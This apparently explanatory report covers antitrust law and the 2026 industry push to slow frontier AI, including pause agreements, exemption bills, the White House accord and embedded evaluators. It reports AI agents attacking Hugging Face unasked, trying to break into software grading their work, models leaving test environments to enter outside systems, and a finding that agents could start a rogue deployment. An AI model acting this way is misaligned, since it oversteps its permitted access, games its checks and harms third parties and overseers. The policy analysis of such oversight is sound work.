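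A pause after a failed test would be shorter and narrower than the engineers' standing ban. Felstead adds that a court might be more lenient because the harm from AI could be catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not parties to any transaction. That is a strong argument for pausing, but it fits poorly with the rule of reason, under which courts consider effects on competition. The companies might do better to argue that fixing a dangerous fault before release gives customers a better product.

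The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) published anonymous opinions from antitrust experts. One doubted that the 1978 ruling lets agencies offset harm to competition with other benefits such as safety. The expert also feared that if safety could justify a restriction, other fashionable social goals would soon be used to justify restrictions too.

Companies have reason to avoid an antitrust case over a pause even if they think they would win. Private plaintiffs can sue as well as the government, and they can collect three times their loss, known as treble damages. If a court found that an illegal three-month pause had cost 10 million subscribers $5 a month each, their loss would be $150 million and the damages $450 million. That is 450 times the maximum fine under New York's AI safety law for a first violation, such as a developer breaking its own safety framework.

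European law leaves more room to justify an agreement that restricts competition. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty also prohibits such agreements, but its third paragraph exempts those that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, and consumers must get a fair share of the benefit. It must also contain only indispensable restrictions, and it must not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. Hua and Belfield's 2021 paper on antitrust and cooperative AI development focuses on EU law.

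Developers could plausibly show that a joint pause was indispensable, because each would fall behind its competitors by pausing alone. The condition that some competition remain is harder to meet if every frontier developer joins, though they would still be competing to sell their existing models. A two-month pause on models with one dangerous capability would be much more likely to meet the conditions than an open-ended slowdown of the whole industry.

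### What developers can already do together

Most other safety cooperation is probably lawful. Felstead thinks that sharing incident reports, testing one another's models and jointly building models for safety research are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, and that courts would probably uphold them under the rule of reason. Companies do have to leave out commercial details such as release dates and prices, because rivals who know them can coordinate without signing an agreement. An incident report can describe how a model evaded its monitoring without mentioning when the company plans to release the model.

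In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. They tested only models that were already public, and *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests they may have done so because they feared antitrust scrutiny. Such tests can reveal faults, but too late to affect the decision to release a model.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 gives joint research some protection. If companies carry out a qualifying project under a contract, courts must apply the rule of reason. If the companies also notify the government, they can limit damages to the actual loss, which would be $150 million instead of $450 million in the example. The act covers joint testing and exchanges of research data. It excludes agreements that restrict how the participants market or supply their products, so it probably doesn't cover a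 pause.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with six members, does some of this work. It funds independent research through an AI Safety Fund and runs a voluntary arrangement for members to share information with each other. It has published few details about that arrangement. Its members do not include SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, or any startups.

Some Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation that threatens all of the forum's members. The forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust concerns had made members careful about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* uses this testimony to argue for a new law, and its authors advised the sponsors of such a law. They also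 acknowledge that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation. A company that does not want to help a competitor can use antitrust law as an excuse.

### The 2026 requests for an exemption

In September 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a deliberate slowdown and for competitors to be allowed to coordinate it. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, replied within days that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Godoy's *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026) reports that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, and the Trump administration called their bid "moat-digging", as Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI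 Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported.

Private plaintiffs have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, which could have harmed paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The accusation doesn't prove that the companies had an agreement, but it gives their lawyers a reason to be wary of future meetings between them.

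Some members of Congress had been working on an exemption before Amodei asked for one. In June, Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, proposed a House amendment that would have protected companies acting in good faith (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). In July, Latta and three colleagues from both parties introduced a separate bill. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) presented it mainly as a defense against distillation by foreign adversaries.

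Beyond distillation, the U.S. Senate bill *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI to reduce certain risks. These include help with weapons of mass destruction, threats to critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and AI self-improvement that creates such dangers. The companies would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction, but they would not have to wait for approval.

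If somebody sued, the companies would have to prove they had acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce these risks. The bill defines "exclusively" to mean that no more than an insubstantial part of the action served another purpose. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop a pause that was likely to increase the risks overall, for instance by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

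The exclusive-purpose test could be hard to pass. In the earlier example, A wants B to pause partly to avoid losing two months of its lead. A plaintiff could argue that protecting this lead was a substantial purpose of the agreement, even though A would not have paused without that protection. A cautious lawyer might still advise against signing.

The bill also would not require anyone to pause, and it would not set a penalty for breaking a pact. It would mainly make a pausing contract more likely to hold up in court, which would make the penalties written into it credible. It would not protect the companies from European law. As of late July, AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) listed only one action for the bill, its introduction in the Senate.

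### Who would gain from an exemption

Ferguson objects to combining regulation with an exemption from competition law. Regulation can keep new companies out of a market, and an exemption lets the companies already in it stop competing. A pause alone would leave the leaders more exposed to competition, because newcomers who had not signed the agreement could keep working while the leaders waited. The leaders would be protected if the law also stopped newcomers from working, or if the leaders agreed to deny them chips or data.

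The bill's statement that it does not permit price-fixing, market division or boycotts applies to the part on sharing information but not to the part on joint delays. A boycott disguised as a pause would probably fail the exclusive-purpose test, but Congress could remove the doubt by extending the statement to joint delays.

Hanley and Rao (2026) reject the exemption altogether. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, they call the companies' request "a ruse" and propose a structure for AI safety talks to serve until "real leadership arrives in Washington". Others also think an exemption is unnecessary. Miller, a practicing lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves developers more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the experts whose views the U.S. Chamber of Commerce collected opposed an exemption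 but wanted guidance from the agencies. One expert noted that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition.

Talks could achieve a good deal if the developers are in an assurance game, though they would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, each company could explain which test results would make it stop and then make its own decision. Its rival might be reassured enough to slow down without any agreement. But a court can infer an agreement from what competitors said to one another before they acted alike. Telling a rival "we will stop if you do" is therefore the most reassuring thing a company can say, but also the most legally dangerous.

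Federal agencies could make talks legally safer without a new statute. Until December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC had joint guidelines on cooperation between competitors. These presumed that a research collaboration was lawful if at least three other independent efforts could substitute for it. That presumption would not have helped with a pause, because a pause would achieve little if three comparable developers kept working. Ferguson voted against withdrawing the guidelines, and in 2026 the agencies sought public comments on new ones. RAND and several other organizations urged the agencies to cover AI safety. New guidelines could explain when the agencies would apply the rule of reason to a pause, but they would not stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing.

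Developers can also ask the Justice Department whether it would sue over a specific plan. The department can say that it does not currently intend to sue, say that it will, or decline to answer. A reply often takes months, which may be longer than the pause, and even a favorable one does not prevent the department from suing later. Companies could shorten the wait by submitting a standard pausing contract for review before any model fails a test.

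Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which Felstead lists among the tools that deserve more study, already offers a stronger form of protection. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies that help provide for the national defense, and it can give the participants a defense against antitrust claims. Using it would require no new law, but the president would have to support the pause, and his administration has already dismissed the companies' request as an attempt to keep out competitors.

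## The 2026 campaign to slow frontier development

The companies' request for an antitrust exemption was part of a wider campaign that their own staff began. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public appeal to the U.S. government. Within three months, the leaders of four rival developers had endorsed slower development, and six technology companies had signed a safety accord with President Trump. No law required any of this, so the campaign is probably the best real-world evidence so far on whether competitors who say they want to slow down together actually do.

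### The employees' appeal

The signatories warned that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

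This was a modest request. It didn't call on anyone to slow down that summer, and someone who thought the current pace was fine could still want a reliable way to slow down if needed. That probably helps explain why such senior people signed, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and Amodei of Anthropic.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that developers may need ways to coordinate. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. In an assurance game, a public list of signatories that includes a rival's chief scientist is an easy way to make each company more confident that the other will cooperate.

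But signing did not commit the signatories' employers to anything. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in another comment that going slower would provide much-needed time, but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Schulman wanted the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In an accident that summer, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, which made the danger more concrete. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, attributed the accident to a swarm of agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents attacked outside systems that were unrelated to their task, and nobody had asked them to. By his account, individual agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to break into the software grading its work. Nobody was hurt, and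 the economic damage was minimal.

Other companies had similar but less severe accidents. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta also disclosed that a model had reached beyond its test environment.

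On August 18, OpenAI announced that it would pause some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it practice tasks and rewarding it when it succeeds. This first pause came almost four weeks before the heads of the big developers publicly agreed that they should all slow down.

### Amodei's reasons and his three steps

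Amodei published his essay on September 12. Days earlier, an Anthropic researcher named Jacob Coxon had resigned, saying that the people building these systems sincerely believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of that happening within ten years above 10 percent, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026).

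Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

His other reason was the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within six to twelve months, between March and September 2027, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not give a probability.

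He also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for one in an open letter. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so in his view researchers would have learned little from studying them longer. Researchers can learn from current models both what works and what goes wrong. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

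By pacing, he meant that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm that they had done so. Companies would not have to stop training models. He proposed three steps, which they need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing access to its work. Anthropic committed to this step alone and asked governments to require it of others.
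2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic had committed only to the first step, admitting embedded evaluators. These evaluators can tell others whether a company is keeping to a limit on development speed, but a company can admit them without slowing down. The second step would slow development, and Amodei made it depend on other companies.

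The third step has its own stages of increasing difficulty. The easiest international agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Shared testing before release would be harder, and a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement would be harder still. Amodei argued that a country would give up relatively little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast".

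### Nine hours of agreement

Amodei's competitors responded the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The essay appeared at 10 a.m. on the American east coast. An hour later Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right", although he had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

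Altman went further than the other two. ABC News reported that he called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He would welcome federal safety standards, but said OpenAI did not have to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to address safety. In an interview released that day, he also said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

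The endorsements from Musk, Altman and Hassabis were striking because the three rarely agree, but they are weaker evidence of future restraint than they seem. A company can honestly say that it would like everyone to slow down whether it is in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Its restraint depends on whether it would still gain by speeding up once its rivals had slowed, which none of the three addressed in what they wrote that day.

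They may also have been thinking about the midterm elections, which were 51 days away. Some legislators were begging the Speaker of the House to keep Congress in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others.

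### A dare, and doubts about self-regulation

That night David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. Regulatory capture is when an industry succeeds in bending regulation to its own benefit.

The challenge was reasonable if the companies were in an assurance game, where a believable announcement might be enough to end a race. The leading developers had just made something close to such an announcement, so if they carried on as before, people could fairly ask what it had meant.

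But companies could fail Sacks's test and still be sincere. In a prisoner's dilemma they would need a regulator, and an explicit agreement to slow down without one might have broken antitrust law. The test was fairest for steps a company could take alone, such as improving security or starting training later.

Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, objected to letting the industry police itself at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine but thought that it came second to his commercial ambitions and was not strong enough to make him delay Anthropic's stock market listing. In his newsletter piece *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) added that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned.

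Karpf was most specific about the evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors can do their job because the law requires banks to admit them and the government can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asked who would pay the evaluators. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he argued that an evaluator doing similar work in the same office for $80,000 would eventually apply to Anthropic. If Anthropic's backers paid a competitive salary instead, the evaluators would depend on the people they were supposed to check. He thought the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

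Money is a serious problem for any private inspector, and Karpf is right that Anthropic could withdraw a voluntary commitment. He is less convincing when he writes that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei asked governments to make evaluators compulsory for his competitors. Karpf answers that Anthropic only asks for rules that give it an advantage, such as a requirement that everyone adopt practices it already has. That may be true, but a rule that gives Anthropic an advantage can still make its rivals safer.

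### Who benefits from a speed limit

Trent made the charge of self-interest more bluntly, writing that the word "frontier" sounds like statesmanship and "functions like a moat". Whether a slowdown protects the leading developer depends on what it limits.

If a follower is three months behind the leader at full speed, a rule that holds both to half speed doubles the lead, because the follower then needs six months to reach the leader's present capability. A rule that instead caps capability, as the safety threshold does in the Fudenberg–Koh model, lets the follower catch up while the leader waits at the cap. Amodei's second step calls for limits on the rate of progress, which would preserve the companies' ranking. Karpf thought Anthropic was winning the race at the time, so the suspicion is understandable.

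Altman supported the plan even though, by Karpf's account, Anthropic was beating OpenAI. A company in second place has little reason to support a plan that would keep it there unless it cares about the danger, fears being overtaken by the companies behind it, or doubts that the plan will take effect. Altman's brief public endorsement does not show which of these applied.

### The White House accord

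On September 29, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" was the name Trump had chosen for AI. The company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most of the others use. The text is one page long, with the signatures on a second page.

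Each company agreed to set up four layers of control, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in detail:

| Layer | Task |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking other systems |
| An internal team | Make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
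| An outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work |
| An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the other three layers and make sure that the company fixes any problems |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and accepted that turning these steps into law might eventually make sense. The accord sets no date by which a company must have an auditor, no penalty for failing to hire one, and no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI. Mascellino noted that it created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves.

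A company could therefore comply fully with the accord while doubling its pace of development. The four layers are meant to establish that a model works as intended, so a company that builds models faster just has more of them to check. The accord also commits companies to less than the Seoul commitments did, which at least ruled out systems whose risks a company could not sufficiently reduce.

It does little to reassure competitors either, because they never see the auditor's report. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and the accord has no equivalent of the public audit summaries that Illinois will require.

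The accord commits xAI and Meta, which received poor grades in the July safety index, to outside audits. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" and something "that the whole industry could come to", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). But the accord is unlikely to make any company slow down, because it suits all of them, including one that sells more chips when the others develop faster.

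Amodei also told reporters that it was only a start. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks, who two weeks earlier had dared the companies to slow down, said they were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump.

On September 29, OpenAI was in the middle of its second pause. It had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on September 20, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and it resumed on October 1, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). At its annual developers' conference during the pause, it nevertheless presented a personal assistant and other products designed to make AI more independent. Customers would hardly have noticed the pause, because a company can keep selling its existing models while it stops training new ones.

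### Amodei's proposals for a law

On November 30, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published a sequel to his September essay. He proposed that a federal law on frontier AI contain five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

The last two elements would change the most, because no state law limits how fast a company may advance. A binding speed limit would also solve the problem Amodei left open in September, which was that his second step depended on his competitors cooperating.

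Dario Amodei wanted a federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that companies that comply with AI legislation should still be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Both positions are some evidence against the charge that Anthropic wants regulation as a shield, since a company with that aim would usually prefer a single national rule and protection from lawsuits.

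Amodei still rejected stopping or pausing AI development altogether, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then develop powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

His proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). They may do better after Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, because Democratic leaders have joined calls for an AI safety law, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). But Trump has dismissed such calls, so a bill that passes both houses could still fail if he vetoes it.

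Amodei also reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, though no law required it, in addition to the six-week training delay and the 14-day wait before using new models in research, which were also voluntary. Lotz reported that no security incident had prompted the training delay, and Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

Of these steps, the 14-day wait comes closest to limiting recursive self-improvement, but the limit is loose. A company that finished four new frontier models a year would wait 56 days that year, and its researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait. Amodei presented the wait as experimental and a small first step.

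Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, supports much of the proposed law but doubts the strategy behind Anthropic's voluntary steps. Amodei admits that his Race to the Top works better when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Rivals may copy Anthropic's safety practices, but they also try to match its models. If those practices are far from good enough, as Mowshowitz believes, encouraging both kinds of imitation does more harm than good.

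### What the companies gave up and what they gained

The clearest evidence on conduct concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. This table covers the period from mid-August to early December 2026:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses and delays | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks from August 18; training and evaluation of its most capable models, September 20 to October 1 | First stage of training its next model, by at least six weeks |
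| Internet access | None during frontier training | Suspended for internal evaluations in October |
| Outside evaluators | Promised in September | At work by November |
| Stock market listing | Postponed beyond 2026 | Completed on November 19 |
| New models | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, in mid-November | Claude Fable 5.2, by mid-November |
| Money | Sought at least $30 billion from private investors | Raised about $81 billion |

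These steps had drawbacks. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, more than a quarter of a three-month lead, though the first affected only part of its training. Cutting off the internet also makes training and testing less realistic, since many of the tasks that customers want AI agents to do are online. OpenAI built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, which should make future pauses quicker to start.

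Altman's decision to postpone the listing is harder to count as a sacrifice. It spared OpenAI the pressure of a share price while it worked on safety, but Basu reported that the company was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. A company that raises the money privately can develop just as fast without going public.

Anthropic did not postpone its listing. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Anthropic had warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The sale supports Karpf's point about Amodei's priorities, but it does not show that Anthropic has become less careful. It gives the company more money for both safety research and larger models,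 and more shareholders who will notice if it loses customers because of a delay.

In November Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. A month earlier it had ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first. So Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose leaders had all endorsed slower development in September, each released one of the world's most capable models within about ten weeks.

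This doesn't prove that they broke their word. Amodei had written that progress would still seem fast, and work on the November models had probably begun long before his essay. Anthropic's six-week delay affects a model that customers have not yet seen. More fundamentally, nobody agreed on a normal speed from which to measure a slowdown, so outsiders can't check a company's claim that it would otherwise have gone even faster.

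Amodei wanted an extra year or two, which he thought could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic would need almost nine six-week delays to gain one year, and its rivals would have to slow down too, or they would reach the dangerous capabilities first.

### Pausing after a failure and slowing because others agreed

Most of the steps that required a company to give something up followed that company's own failures. OpenAI paused in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and again in September after another model reached the internet. Anthropic cut off internet access in October when it found that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, as it explained in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

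A company has its own reasons to stop after an accident like this. It has to find the fault, it may face lawsuits, and a second accident would look much worse than the first. These risks make moving fast less attractive, which can make a company careful even in a prisoner's dilemma. The effect lasts until the company believes it has fixed the problem and is again tempted to speed up.

Restraint of this kind also tends to come late. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the White House accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The work continued despite these warnings until the accident stopped it.

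Anthropic's six-week delay is different because no accident forced it. It shows that a leading company will give up some time as a precaution, which a pure racing model does not predict. Yet it was one company's decision, and Amodei did not make it conditional on his rivals' actions. The same is true of the 14-day wait and Anthropic's embedded evaluators.

None of these steps is a clear case of a company slowing down because others had agreed to do the same. OpenAI's September pause began eight days after the four leaders' endorsements, but OpenAI paused because of its own model. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, the other developers would also have stopped work on similar models, but OpenAI describes only its own pause.

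Companies may have coordinated more than they admit. Given the lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow down, a company that held back in response to a rival would be legally safer saying it had decided on its own. But other developers have little reason to join a slowdown that companies have to hide.

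## Checking that rivals keep an agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their work in the second half of 2026, but a competitor would have had almost no way to confirm it. Anthropic's six-week delay involved a model that no customer had seen, and its 14-day wait before using a new model for research leaves no obvious trace outside the company. To rely on a rival's restraint, a developer needs information that the rival normally keeps secret.

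### What a competitor would have to see

Suppose two developers agree not to train models above a certain capability level until they have better safeguards. In January, one of them breaks the agreement and starts training such a model. It trains the model for three months, tests it and uses it internally for two more, and releases it in June. A rival that learns of the model only from the release finds out five months after the breach began. In the Fudenberg–Koh example, that is the longest delay an agreement can survive at a hazard of 0.11 a year.

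The rival would need to know about the training run while it was under way, and about the finished model before its release. It would also want to know how much of the developer's research was being done by AI, since a company could keep a promise about training runs while using its existing models to find ways to make the next run far more effective. Finally, it would need to know which safeguards were in use. A developer may promise monitoring software in its published safety framework, but an outsider can't tell from the document whether the software is running.

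Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. That division matters in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, where three laboratories could greatly reduce the danger by agreeing to devote only a small share of their computing power to capability research. Anthropic published its figures, but a company's own numbers won't reassure a rival that suspects it of cheating. Anthropic therefore plans to have outsiders monitor the figures.

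For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to their most capable internal models, including unreleased ones. METR could also read the raw text in which the models reason before they answer, and the companies told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to stop.

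METR did not tie the exercise to any product release, which removes one source of delay. But the exercise covered only one month, and a developer could do a lot between two such exercises.

### The access Anthropic promised and gave

In September 2026 Amodei promised a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. He called this the key step for making any promise about pacing verifiable.

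According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the access is meant to let evaluators observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and talk directly to employees. The conversations may be especially useful because an employee can mention a project missing from the documents the company hands over.

On September 18, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and in early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six-person METR team uses Anthropic's equipment and offices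 and has about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

Other companies have mostly made promises. OpenAI said it would also have embedded evaluators, and it plans to let outside groups test models during training, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported the idea. The White House accord commits Google, Meta and xAI, among others, to an outside auditor or evaluator, but it does not require this person to work inside the company.

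The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter in which evaluators set out their own conditions. It came from the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell also signed it. The signatories ask for the same access as a company's internal assessors, access to the board, freedom to publish, and protection from retaliation. They also want each developer to admit several evaluators with different specialties, which would make it harder for a company to rely on one friendly firm.

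### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Embedded evaluators differ from bank supervisors, whom Amodei cited as a precedent, in their legal powers and in who chooses them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency charges American national banks compulsory fees for supervision but assigns the examiners itself, so a bank can't hire a more lenient one. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, choose their own evaluators.

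Anthropic also pays Accenture directly. It says that money from a common pool or a government would be better, but neither exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's October update requires evaluators to be independent and rules out those who hold equity in the company, so Accenture is an awkward first choice.

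METR has different ties to AI companies, which have given it access to their models and to tokens, the units in which companies meter model use. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared center that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

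*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their links to effective altruism. Many people in that philanthropic movement consider advanced AI extremely dangerous, so these critics presumably worry more that evaluators will exaggerate risks than that they will hide them.

METR's record gives some reason to trust it. In May 2026 it reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI research and decided that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model, and METR thought the small sample and the framing of the questions made the survey weak evidence. Social ties did not prevent that criticism. But criticizing a company's argument is much less damaging to it than announcing that it has broken an agreement, and METR has not yet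 had to make such an announcement about a company whose offices it works in.

A government evaluator would depend on politicians rather than on a developer's goodwill. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's center for AI standards, which is supposed to be independent, were asked to report informally to a White House office. An administration could use such an evaluator to protect a favored company or punish another. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of December 15, 2026, to propose how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

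### What the evaluators may publish

Bank examiners normally keep their findings confidential, because their agency can order a bank to fix a problem. An embedded evaluator has no agency that can give such orders. Its main power is to tell people what it found, so its right to publish matters more than a bank examiner's would.

Amodei promised that evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators published. The companies worried that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that the evaluators it already knew decided for themselves what to publish, though it reviews and approves reports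 by new ones. OpenAI said it removes secret details but does not want to approve whole reports, and that reviewers can say when it has made large cuts.

METR's agreement with Anthropic does not let the company veto findings. Anthropic can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, but it also decides whether a passage belongs in one of them.

The first large test came in November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and say that redactions had occurred, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR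 had found most informative, to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

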